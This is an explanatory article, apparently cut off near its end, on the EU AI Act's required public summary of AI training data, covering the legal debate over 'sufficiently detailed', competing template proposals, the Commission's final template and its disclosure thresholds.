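# The EU AI Act's Public Summary of Training Data: How Much Detail It Requires and What It Can Reveal

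## What the AI Act requires companies to publish about training data

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the data used to train the model, known as the public summary of training content. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks and fit into many different products. The provider is the company or body that places the model on the EU market.

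Providers must fill in a template that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued on 24 July 2025 with a notice explaining its reasons, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces this requirement. The Act calls for a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and most of the argument since then has been about what those two words mean. Copyright holders want enough detail to find out whether a company used their works, while AI companies want to keep competitors from learning how they choose their data.

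### Where training data comes from

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* page reproduces, mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. For a language model, the training software takes a passage of text and has the model predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. It then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Developers call this first stage of training pre-training. Because nobody has to label the data, developers can use almost any text, and they gather enormous amounts of it. The top size bracket for text on the Commission's template starts at 10 trillion tokens, roughly the length of 75 million novels.

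After pre-training, a model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it to do so in post-training, using far less data, chosen more carefully. People write example answers for the model to imitate. People or other AI models then compare the model's answers, and reinforcement learning, a method of trial, error and reward, trains it to give the preferred kind more often. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse certain requests.

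The data for both stages comes from several sources, and much of it comes from the web. A developer can download a public dataset that somebody else compiled, such as a release of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, or it can run its own crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. The same newspaper article may well be collected both ways, but the template has separate rules for each.

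Developers also use training data from outside the open web. They may license works from a publisher or from a society that manages rights for many authors, or obtain a private database through an intermediary. They may use data their customers produce, such as social media posts and chatbot conversations, scan printed books, or pay people to write and label examples. They may also train on synthetic data, which is the output of an AI model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The Brussels think tank Bruegel observes that newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, depend more on reinforcement learning with synthetic data, often from other AI models. Bruegel infers from this that copyright-protected training data is becoming less important.

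According to the European Commission, the summary must cover every training stage and every source, whether or not copyright or any other right protects the material. It does not have to cover material that a finished model looks up while answering a question, such as a news article that a chatbot finds through a web search and quotes, unless the model also learns from that material. The Commission concedes that such material may strongly influence a model's output, and it invites providers to describe it voluntarily. The summary may therefore leave out the use that a news publisher cares about most.

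### What "sufficiently detailed" could mean

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to "draw up and make publicly available a ..." of their training content, using the AI Office's template, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The Act does not define "sufficiently detailed", as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *How to train your GPAI model*. The closest guidance is in Recital 107, a numbered paragraph in the Act's preamble. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

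Under Recital 107, the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders", to exercise and enforce their rights. A summary "sufficient" for that purpose could require a lot of detail. A novelist who suspects that a company copied her book needs to know whether it used that book, and a statement that it used "fiction" would not help her make a legal claim. Yet the recital also says that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and that it must take account of trade secrets and confidential business information. The recital's examples fall between these two levels of detail, with a list of the main data collections, such as large databases or archives, and a narrative account of everything else.

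Part of the conflict goes away because "comprehensive" concerns breadth and "technically detailed" concerns depth. A comprehensive summary may not leave out a whole kind of source, such as user data. The meaning of "technically detailed" is less clear. A record of filter settings is technical, but a list of book titles is long without being technical, so a copyright holder can argue that the recital does not rule one out. The European Commission took the opposite view, reasoning that naming specific works would go beyond the "summary" that the article requires and citing the recital's contrast between comprehensive and technical. Its template requires finer detail only where people need it to exercise their rights "in a meaningful manner". The Commission's reading determines what companies must file today, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what an EU law means.

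Copyright holders are the only group the recital names, but the Commission's notice lists others who could benefit. People whose personal data a company scraped or collected may find it easier to use their privacy rights. Businesses that build on a model can judge how diverse its data is, for example in languages, and correct for gaps. Researchers can study the risks of particular data. Customers and competitors can learn whether a company trained its model on user data or on the output of another company's model. Because these groups need different information, a summary that helps one may be of little use to another.

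The AI Office also does not make up for missing detail by examining the data itself. Under *Recital 108*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Office monitors whether a provider has met its copyright-related duties "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment" of the training data. The Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and may demand corrections, but it will not find out for the novelist whether her book was in the data. She has to pursue that under ordinary copyright law, which the Act does not change.

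### The companion duty on opt-outs

In addition to the summary, the Act requires each provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53(1)(c)), including its rule on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or other data. The 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work mine it without the owner's permission. Lawyers widely regard this exception as covering AI training, according to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025). But Article 4(3) of the directive lets rightsholders opt out by reserving their rights, after which a company generally needs a licence to mine their works. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. A common way to express it is robots.txt, a small file on a website that lists the parts crawlers should leave alone.

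The copyright policy must enable the provider to identify opt-outs and comply with them, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". *Recital 106*, in the European Commission's edition, applies this duty to any provider on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under laxer rules elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that this wording refers explicitly to the policy. It does not mention the summary, but this probably matters little, because the duty to publish a summary follows from placing the model on the EU market. A company that trained its model in California has to describe its training data like any other provider.

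The two duties are linked in practice, because outsiders can check whether a company follows its copyright policy only if they know something about the data it collected. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template says the summary should help rightsholders assess how far a provider has complied with the conditions for lawful mining. The FAQ also says that the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the copyright policy but not the summary. The template is mandatory for the summary and is the only guidance on it.

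### Who gets to see what

The public summary is the least detailed of the documents that Article 53 requires. Providers must also keep the technical documentation listed in Annex XI for the authorities, and give a shorter set, listed in Annex XII, to companies that build the model into their own products.

| Who can read it | Document | What it covers on training data | Does it bind open-source models? |
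|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Summary, Article 53(1)(d) | Main sources and some processing steps, on the template | Yes |
| AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | Origin, amount, cleaning and filtering, and how the provider obtained and selected the data | Only if the model poses systemic risk |
| Developers who build on the model | Documentation, Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Type and origin of the data, and methods of curation | Only if the model poses systemic risk |

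Unlike the public, the authorities can therefore learn how a company chose and filtered its data, but they must keep what they receive confidential. The amount of detail they receive varies, because the European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, downstream developers also receive information on curation, though the provider may withhold trade secrets. The template for the public summary requires the provider to name its largest public datasets and many of the websites it crawled, which Annex XII does not explicitly require it to disclose to downstream developers.

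Providers of open-source models must also publish the summary and have a copyright policy. Article 53(2) exempts them only from points (a) and (b), the duties towards the authorities and downstream developers, and only if they publish the model under a free and open licence, together with its weights and information on its architecture and use. Models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most advanced ones, do not get this exemption. For other open-source models, the summary is therefore the only account of the training data that Article 53 requires the provider to write, so its level of detail matters more than it does for a closed model.

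### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, nine days after the template appeared. By the time a model goes on the EU market, its provider must publish the summary on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. If the provider later trains the model on additional data that changes the summary's content, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. A company that modifies somebody else's model so heavily that it becomes the provider of the modified model describes only the data it added and names the original model.

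The duty to publish a summary carried no penalty for its first year. Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, applied the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025 but delayed Article 101, which covers fines. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Under the transitional rule in activeMind.legal's *Article 111*, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that released a model in July 2025 can therefore lawfully have no summary for it in December 2026. The summary for such a model may omit information that no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, provided that the company states and justifies the gaps.

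The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 100 billion could be fined up to EUR 3 billion. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the provider before deciding. It must also weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, so a late or thin summary would be very unlikely to receive the maximum fine. The Commission can separately fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. For the most advanced models, at least, the AI Office prefers to start with talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes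 "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool, with formal powers available if needed.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It became known mainly for delaying the duties for high-risk AI. The duties for systems in fields such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament and Council (2026) explain in the law's preamble that standards and national authorities were not ready.

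That delay does not apply to the training-data summary. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists all the amendments, and none changes Article 53, Article 101, Annexes XI or XII, or the dates for general-purpose models. The related changes are small. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice by a legal act and now only assesses whether it is adequate, which affects the copyright policy but not the summary. The AI Office gained powers to inspect some AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model, but these powers concern the finished systems, not the duties in Article 53. For many other breaches of the Act, the Omnibus also capped fines for mid-sized companies at the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. For providers of general-purpose models of any size, the cap is still the higher of the two.

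## Rival proposals for how detailed the summary should be

Between June 2024 and January 2025, campaigners, a trade association and public bodies all drafted templates for the summary. Granularity, meaning how finely a summary describes the training data, involves five separate choices, and the proposals differ on all of them. The debate often treated these choices as a single question of how much detail the AI Office should require.

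### Five questions about granularity

The most obvious choice is which unit a provider has to name. The coarsest unit is a category, such as "news articles", followed by a dataset, such as Common Crawl, and then a domain name, such as example.com. The address of a single page and the individual work, such as a photograph or novel, are more specific still. Pages and works do not match one to one, since a photo agency may show forty pictures on one page and pirate sites may offer the same novel at dozens of addresses.

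A form must also specify how much of the data the named units have to cover. *EU Training Data Transparency*, a post by Hugging Face, which hosts many open models and datasets, reports that the public web dataset FineWeb contains pages from 4 million domains. The top 100 domains account for 5% of the pages, the top 1,000 for 13%, and the top 10,000, which are 0.25% of the domains, for 28%. A short list can therefore describe a good part of the data and still omit almost every website in it. That may suit a researcher who wants to know roughly what a model learned from, but it is little help to the owner of a small website.

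A provider can report the amount of training data as 14.2 trillion tokens or "more than 10 trillion", and it can give one total or a figure for each dataset. Readers need separate figures to see how heavily the model relied on a particular source. Even exact numbers can mislead, because different models split text into tokens differently and the same books yield different counts. For this reason, *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), by Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, recommends that providers link to or describe their tokenizer, the program that splits the text.

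Collection dates matter because websites change. A newspaper that added an opt-out to its robots.txt file in 2024 may need to know when a provider collected its pages to tell whether the provider ignored the opt-out. Businesses that build on a model can also use the dates to judge how current its training data is.

Finally, a form could require providers to describe how they processed the data. Before training, developers typically remove duplicates, spam and pages that score badly on quality filters, so a website listed as a source may have contributed little or nothing to the model.

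A summary can be detailed on one of these questions and vague on another. Most providers name Common Crawl as a source but don't say which version they used, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin. Common Crawl regularly releases new versions, so readers cannot look up which web pages the dataset contained. In its 2021 paper on the language model Gopher, Google DeepMind named the top 20 domains in its web dataset. Hugging Face puts their share at 15% of the data, so the list is specific but leaves out most of the dataset.

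### From copyrighted works to all training content

The duty to publish a summary comes from the European Parliament. *Sufficiently detailed* (2024), a policy brief by Warso, Gahntz and Keller from Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, reports that Parliament responded with amendments after organisations of authors and other rightsholders raised concerns about companies training generative models on creative work. Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, according to *Key amendments by the EU Parliament to the EU AI Act* (Tanna, Dunning and Rayner, 2023). One amendment, reproduced by the law firm Freshfields, required providers of foundation models used for generative AI to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of how they had used training data "protected under copyright law". "Foundation models" was the earlier term for roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models.

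Under that wording, a provider would have had to work out which of its data was under copyright. That is hard for billions of web pages, because copyright doesn't require registration and its length varies by country. Some AI industry representatives called the transparency requirements "technically infeasible", according to *New EU AI legislation* by the non-profit Knowledge Ecosystem International.

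The negotiators of the final Act dropped the proposal to limit the summary to copyrighted content. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, had urged lawmakers in November 2023 to look beyond such content. In the December 2023 compromise, quoted in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (2023), the summary covers "the content used for training of the general-purpose AI model", so providers no longer had to separate protected data from the rest. The change also made the summary relevant to people with interests other than copyright, who Warso and colleagues say include children, consumers and researchers.

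Copyright holders lost something in the exchange, because a summary of the use of protected works arguably points to the works themselves, whereas a summary of all content can treat them as one part of a much larger whole. The negotiators also left the level of detail to a template from the AI Office, so both sides took their argument to the new office, which the Commission did not set up until January 2024.

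### Two readings of the final text

AI companies and the Commission read the Act as excluding a list of works. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Article 53(1)(d) requires a summary, and a summary leaves things out.
2. Recital 107 calls for a text that is "generally comprehensive" in scope "instead of technically detailed".
3. The recital's examples stop at the main data collections and allow a narrative explanation of everything else.
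4. Under Recital 108, the AI Office does not assess the data work by work, so lawmakers cannot have expected a list of works.
5. A provider therefore does not have to name individual works.

In its notice, the Commission relies on the first three steps. Some companies and other stakeholders added the fourth. Some model providers wanted to go further and name only their main data sources.

The fullest case for the opposite reading comes from Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024), in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*. They wrote it for the CSPLA, the council that advises France's culture minister on copyright, and the ministry wanted it to inform France's position in Brussels. They argue:

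1. Lawmakers created the summary to help rightsholders exercise and enforce their rights, and the EU's Court of Justice regularly insists that EU rules must be effective.
2. Rightsholders cannot enforce their rights unless they can find out whether a provider used their works.
3. "Comprehensive in its scope" means that the summary covers all the content. The recital mentions the main data collections only as an example.
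4. The word "summary" therefore allows a provider to leave out techniques, such as filtering and tokenization, but not sources.
5. A provider must list its sources finely enough for rightsholders to recognise a possible use of their works.

The argument from Recital 108 is the weakest part of the companies' case. Bensamoun and colleagues reply that the recital limits what the AI Office has to check, not what a provider has to publish. That seems right, since a tax office that inspects only a few receipts can still require a business to keep them all. The examples in Recital 107 do not settle the question either, because the European Commission went beyond them. The recital would allow a narrative explanation of scraped data, but the Commission's template requires a list of domain names. The Commission describes this list as being in "a summarised narrative form", which stretches the meaning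 of "narrative" considerably.

Bensamoun and colleagues, who defend the French reading, read too much into the word "facilitate". The recital aims to facilitate the exercise of rights, and a partial list already does that for many people. They treat this aim as a promise that every rightsholder can find out whether a provider used their works. On the length of the list this would require, they write that "it does not matter if billions of lines have to be filled in", because AI companies are used to handling such volumes. That addresses whether providers could produce a list of billions of page addresses, but not whether such a list would be a summary. Most people would call a complete list of contents an inventory, so the Commission's conclusion on single works looks safer, although the Court of Justice could still disagree.

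But neither reading determines how detailed the summary should be, between naming whole datasets and listing individual works. A provider could name the top domains, all domains or every page, and the Act left that choice to the AI Office.

### The proposals side by side

Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation published the first detailed proposal in June 2024 and a revised version, Warso, Gahntz and Keller's *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024), that September. The French task force presented its own form on 9 December 2024. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include leading AI developers, launched an industry version on 14 January 2025 in *AI Transparency* (2025). Three days later the European AI Office presented its draft in the slides *Template for summary of training data* (2025).

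Hugging Face filled in the Commission's final template for its own language model in *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The last row of the table therefore describes that template, not a rival proposal.

| Proposal | Unit named | Share covered | Amounts | Dates | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, as announced in January 2025 | Types of data and main sources | Main sources | None mentioned | None mentioned | How the provider selects and uses the data |
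| European AI Office, draft of January 2025 | Datasets and domain names | Datasets above 5% of their category; top 10% of domains per modality | Exact size per modality for each kind of source | Collection period for large datasets and for scraping | Opt-outs and removal of unwanted content |
| Warso and colleagues, September 2024 | Datasets and domain names | All datasets; top 5% or 100,000 domains per modality | Exact total, plus the size and percentage of each dataset | Date range for each source | Filtering, sampling, labelling, anonymisation and other steps |
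| Bensamoun and colleagues, December 2024 | Domain names for open content, page addresses for other web content | Everything harvested | Size of each harvested dataset | Harvest date of each page address | Only steps to comply with the law |
| European Commission, final template, as used by Hugging Face | Datasets and domain names | Large public datasets and top domains | Three broad ranges per modality | Collection period, where practicable | Opt-outs and removal of illegal content |

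The French proposal ties the level of detail to the legal risk of the source. For works in the public domain or under a free licence, a provider would list only the domain names. For everything else it scraped from the web, it would list each page address with the date, and explain how it respected opt-outs and avoided pirate sites. A dataset that mixed open and protected content would fall under the stricter rule, which gives providers a reason to keep the two apart. For licensed works, a provider would say only whether it had signed agreements and in which sector, because the proposal treats the list of contracts as a trade secret.

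They also leave out filtering and tokenization. They acknowledge that, because the list covers what a crawler collected, some of the pages on it may never have reached the model, and that a provider facing a complaint would have to prove this. The gap matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know what shaped the model's behaviour, but less for copyright, since collecting a work already means copying it, which requires permission or an exception.

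The blueprint has the opposite strengths. It is meant to serve all the interests it identifies, including privacy and research, and would require far more detail about amounts and processing. A provider would list every dataset with its size, percentage of the total, curators and languages. It would also describe its filters, including details such as the score at which it accepted or rejected a text. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) defends describing the filters, arguing that filtering and anonymisation can materially change what is in the data and how a model responds. The argument is sound, but filter scores are about as close as a summary can come to the technical detail that Recital 107 rules out.

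The blueprint asks for less detail on web content than the French form does. It would require the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each modality, but does not specify which figure applies when they differ. For a dataset the size of FineWeb, 5% would be 200,000 domains. Hugging Face supported the blueprint's approach to web data after one of its researchers contributed advice. In its view, a list of top domains lets interested people investigate the sites themselves, without requiring developers to predict what those people will want to know.

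The original brief defines a source as the place where data comes from, such as the web or a company's users, and a dataset as the filtered and formatted material that developers extract from it. The first version of the form asked about sources and datasets separately, so a reader could not always match a dataset to its source. The September 2024 revision requires providers to give the sources of each dataset, according to *Sufficiently detailed summary* (Warso, Keller and Gahntz, 2024).

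CCIA's template requires by far the least detail in how providers list their data. A provider would disclose types of data, such as podcasts or books, and its main sources, which could be as general as "the scraping of public websites". From that description, a newspaper would learn only that the provider had scraped the web. The provider would also explain how it selected the data and used it for training. On paper this goes further than the French form, which leaves out filtering, but CCIA's announcement does not specify how much the provider would have to explain. The first of CCIA's eight principles is that transparency may not compromise model safety, trade secrets or confidential business information. In an earlier position paper, quoted by Open Future, CCIA wanted trade secrets safeguarded "at all costs".

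The AI Office proposed a compromise in which the level of detail depended on the kind of source. In its slides, it described the aim as disclosing "the ingredients but not the secret recipe". Providers would measure text in tokens or bytes, images by number, and audio and video in minutes. They would tick boxes for content types such as fiction, news or legal documents. For web data, they would name the top 10% of domains in each modality, while small companies would name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever was lower. On FineWeb's figures, 1,000 domains would cover 13% of the pages. For licensed data, providers would give only the size, and for user data, the size and the services it came from.

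The rule for datasets was the weakest part of the draft. A provider would have to name a dataset only if it made up more than 5% of the data in its category, for example of all public datasets. At most 19 datasets can each exceed 5% of a total, and a provider that used 30 datasets of equal size would not have to name any. Open Future pointed out that a provider could also split a large dataset to stay under the threshold, for instance by dividing Common Crawl by language or by domain endings such as .be and .com. Common Crawl already comes in dated versions, so a provider might not even have to split it. Open Future also noted that text datasets tend to be smaller than image or video datasets, so a single threshold would lead to text being underreported. It asked for a complete list, or at least a much lower threshold. The blueprint's requirement to name the larger collection that a dataset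 belongs to would also help, because it would make splitting easier to spot.

Hugging Face's summary is dated 25 July 2025, one day after the Commission published the template. The company offers it as an example for open-source models trained exclusively on public datasets. These models are the easiest to summarise, because their providers have no private contracts or user data to protect and can link to everything they used. The example does not show how the template works for a company with confidential information to protect.

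### The consultations and the final text

The AI Office first asked for views from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received over 430 responses. Its slides summarise the two camps. Industry opposed disclosing specific works or page addresses, precise percentages, specific data treatment processes, model architecture and legal advice. Rightsholders and NGOs wanted work-by-work disclosure of all data used to train and test a model, and did not want trade secrets used as a reason to withhold essential information. They also asked for the "data-cleaning standards" behind synthetic data.

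The AI Office presented its draft on 17 January 2025 and gave participants in the Code of Practice's copyright working group two weeks to comment, in at most 500 words. The Commission says the final template takes into account comments from 111 stakeholders, including model providers, rightsholder organisations, academics and public authorities. The Commission also discussed the draft with a working group of the European Parliament and a subgroup of the AI Board, which represents the member states.

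Most of the changes between the draft and the final template made the summary less detailed. The largest change was to how providers report the amount of data. The draft required a size for each kind of source, so a reader could have worked out, for example, how much of a model's text came from users' conversations and how much from the web. Readers can't do this with the final template, where a provider chooses one of three very broad size ranges per modality for all sources together. The Commission wanted to keep the exact mix of sources confidential, and industry largely got what it wanted on this question.

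Private datasets also became harder to identify. The draft would have required providers to name large datasets acquired from third parties other than rightsholders. Under the final text, providers name these datasets only if they are already publicly known or the provider wants to make them known, and otherwise describe them in general terms. Providers must still list the top 10% of domains, but in one list that represents all modalities instead of a list for each.

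The section on processing became narrower too. The draft would have required providers to say what content they considered unwanted and how they removed it, such as by using keyword lists or classifiers, which are models that sort content into types. Open Future had objected that this let each provider define "unwanted". The final template covers the removal of illegal content, which providers cannot define for themselves. Much of what a developer might filter out for safety reasons is legal, so providers no longer have to mention removing it.

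The Commission asked for more than the draft did in two places. A provider that trains on the output of an AI model not on the EU market, including its own, must now describe that model and, if known and relevant to people's rights, the data used to train it. Otherwise a company could avoid disclosing a source by passing it through another model first. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list and used its content for training.

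## What the official template asks for and how its thresholds work

The final template is a form of about six pages, with boxes to tick and spaces for short descriptions. Section 1 identifies the provider and the model and describes the training data as a whole. Section 2 covers each source of data in turn, and Section 3 covers opt-outs and illegal content. The European Commission calls the form a "common minimal baseline", and nearly every part ends with an optional box where a provider can disclose more.

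As in the draft, the level of detail required varies by source. The Commission asked for more detail where the information is already public, and less where an answer would show competitors what a company buys.

| Part of the form | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data overall (1.3) | Modalities, a size band for each, types of content, languages, latest collection date | Exact size, share of each source |
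| Public datasets (2.1) | Names and links for datasets above 3% of the public data in a modality, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data (2.2.1) | Yes or no, and the modalities | Licensors, works, amounts |
| Other private datasets (2.2.2) | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names of datasets the public does not know about |
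| Crawled data (2.3) | Crawlers and their behaviour, period, kinds of websites, top 10% of domain names | All other domains, page addresses |
| User data (2.4) | Yes or no, the services it came from, the modalities | Amounts, dates |
| Synthetic data (2.5) | Yes or no, the modalities, the AI models that produced it | Amounts |
| Other sources (2.6) | A narrative description | Titles, amounts |
| Opt-outs (3.1) | Measures for respecting them, and whether the provider signed the Code of Practice | Which websites opted out |
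| Illegal content (3.2) | A general description of measures | Details of filters, all other data selection |

### The size bands

In Section 1 the provider gives its contact details, the model's exact name, the name of any model it modified and the date of release in the EU. It then ticks each modality in the training data and one of three size bands for each. The bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The provider counts the data left after pre-processing, so if it collected 30 trillion tokens and filtering removed 80% of them, it counts 6 trillion and ticks the middle band. It may leave out datasets that keep changing.

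The upper end of the middle band for text is 10,000 times its lower end. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured ten well-known training datasets, which range from 7.8 billion tokens (OpenWebText) to 2.7 trillion (mC4-en), about 350 times as many. A company that trained on any one of the ten would tick the same box.

The top band has no upper limit. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard notes that a small open model with 3 billion weights falls in the same band as the flagship models of Google and OpenAI. Of the 11 summaries Maynard compared, six were in the top band, five in the middle and none in the lowest. The lowest band probably suits only companies that modify an existing model, because they report just the data they added.

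Open Future, which had campaigned for exact figures, objected to the template's broad ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), published six days after the template appeared. The Commission wants to keep the mix of sources confidential, which explains why providers don't have to give a size for each source. That is a weaker reason for making the overall total so vague, because a total of, say, 14 trillion tokens wouldn't reveal how much came from licensed books and how much from the web. It would, however, show competitors how far the company had scaled up its data, which companies do guard.

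In the rest of Section 1, the provider describes the types of content, such as fiction, press articles or source code, and the languages in the data, particularly the EU's official ones. The provider also gives the month it last collected data and states whether it keeps training the model on newer material. If the provider writes more than "multilingual", the language entry could help a business judge whether the model has seen much Estonian, for example.

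### Public datasets and the 3% threshold

A dataset counts as public if a third party compiled it and anyone can download it for free, whether or not it is lawful. The form warns that the content of a free dataset may still be subject to rights, so a collection of pirated books that anyone can download seems to count as public too.

A provider must name and link to a public dataset if it exceeds 3% of all the public data the provider used in any one modality. For a company that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's early LLaMA model, has about 1 trillion tokens by Elazar and colleagues' count, so the company would have to name it. C4, a filtered collection of English web pages that Google built from Common Crawl, has 154 billion, and The Pile, a mixed collection of English text, has 286 billion.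 The company could leave both unnamed and describe them in general terms, even though The Pile contains whole books, including a 28-million-token encyclopaedia of the social sciences.

Because the threshold is a percentage, the more public data a company trains on, the larger the dataset it can leave unnamed. At 50 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 1.5 trillion tokens, and the company no longer has to name RedPajama either. A small developer that trained on five public datasets of about equal size would have to name them all.

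Counting each modality separately catches some datasets that a count of text alone would miss. LAION-2B-en, a collection of 2.3 billion images with captions, contains only 30 billion tokens of text, or 0.3% of the text in the example. Its images still put it on the list, because they would fall below 3% of a company's public images only if the company had more than 77 billion.

The Commission also closed the loophole that Open Future had found in the draft. Providers may not split a dataset to get under the threshold, and filtering a collection does not turn it into a new one. It is still unclear how this applies to Common Crawl, whose dated releases the form mentions as examples of public datasets. A company that drew equally on 40 releases and on no other public text could argue that each release was a separate dataset making up 2.5% of the total, and name none of them. The AI Office would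 probably reject that argument because of the ban on splitting.

At most 33 datasets can each exceed 3% of a total, so the list of names in each modality is always short. The Commission justifies asking for names on the ground that these datasets are already public. That is a good reason to ask for the names of all of them, since naming a small public dataset reveals little that naming a large one would not. The better argument for a threshold is Recital 107, which refers to the "main" data collections.

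### Licensed and private datasets

For data that a company licensed from rightsholders or their representatives, the form has one yes-or-no question and a row of boxes for the modalities. A company answers yes whether it licensed one photo archive or most of its training data. The European Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know about the contracts because they signed them. Open Future criticised this field as minimal.

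The Commission's reasoning works for a newspaper that negotiated its own deal. It is weaker for an individual author, because the form counts licences from content aggregators and from collective management organisations, which license on behalf of many authors. An author whose publisher or collecting society agreed to a deal may not hear of it from them, and a "yes" beside "text" on a company's summary isn't enough to identify it.

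Companies must name private datasets obtained from other sources, such as data brokers, only if the datasets are already publicly known. The template doesn't define how well known a dataset has to be or who decides. Exempting datasets that aren't publicly known makes sense if the aim is to protect trade secrets, but it also means that companies disclose least about the purchases outsiders are least likely to discover themselves.

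### The domain list in numbers

The form asks more questions about data scraped by the provider or on its behalf than about any other source. The provider names its crawlers, states their purposes, and describes how they behave when they encounter a paywall, a captcha or a robots.txt file. It also gives the first and last month of collection and describes the kinds of websites it covered, such as news sites, forums or government portals.

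A large company then lists the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by amount of content, as long as it used some of that content for training. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

How much of the data such a list covers depends on how unevenly the content is spread. A common first guess for data of this kind is Zipf's law, which the linguist George Kingsley Zipf made famous with word frequencies. With an exponent of 1, the second-largest domain holds half as much as the largest, the third-largest holds a third as much, and the domain at rank r holds 1/r as much. If the largest domain holds an amount C, the k largest together hold

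C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k).

The sum in brackets is the harmonic number H(k), which is close to ln k + 0.577 for large k. Dividing the total for the top k domains by the total for all N domains in the crawl cancels C, so the top k hold a share of H(k)/H(N).

For a crawl of 1,000,000 domains, H(N) is about 14.39. A large company lists 100,000 of them, and H(100,000) is about 12.09, so the list covers 12.09/14.39, or 84%, of the content. The 900,000 unnamed domains hold the other 16%. If the crawl contains 10 trillion tokens, that is 1.6 trillion tokens, or an average of 1.8 million per unnamed domain, about as much text as 13 novels. The largest unnamed domain has almost 7 million tokens, or about 50 novels.

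For a small company, 5% of the domains would be 50,000, so the limit of 1,000 applies. H(1,000) is about 7.49, and the list covers 52% of the content. The 5% figure only matters for a crawl of fewer than 20,000 domains. For any larger crawl, a small company lists 1,000 domains.

The European Commission says that rightsholders need to know the most important websites, but that a complete list could expose trade secrets and would no longer be a summary. Its notice gives no reason for choosing 10% over 5% or 50%. The Commission defends the lower limit for small companies as keeping their burden proportionate, but a company has to measure and rank all its domains to find the top 1,000, and publishing a longer list after that takes almost no extra work.

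### What real web data looks like

Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 overstates how much of the scraped text the rule covers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports 15,928,138 domains in C4. *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset* (Tietze, 2023) gives figures from the Washington Post's lookup tool for that dataset. It lists washingtonpost.com at rank 11 with 55 million tokens and a small discussion forum at rank 106,350 with 190,000. Zipf's law predicts that the newspaper would have about 9,700 times as many tokens as the forum, but it has only about 290 times as many.

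Further down the ranking, Zipf's law fits much better. Willison (2023), in *19th April 2023*, found 189,767 tokens at rank 106,649, and the blog post *I for one welcome our Robot Overlords* (2023) reports 40,000 at rank 588,054. The smallest site on Tietze's list has 32,000 tokens at rank 718,385. Between the first and last of these sites, the rank rises almost sevenfold and the size falls about sixfold, close to the prediction. The mismatch is therefore among the largest sites, which are much smaller than the law suggests, so a short list of them covers far less than it would predict.

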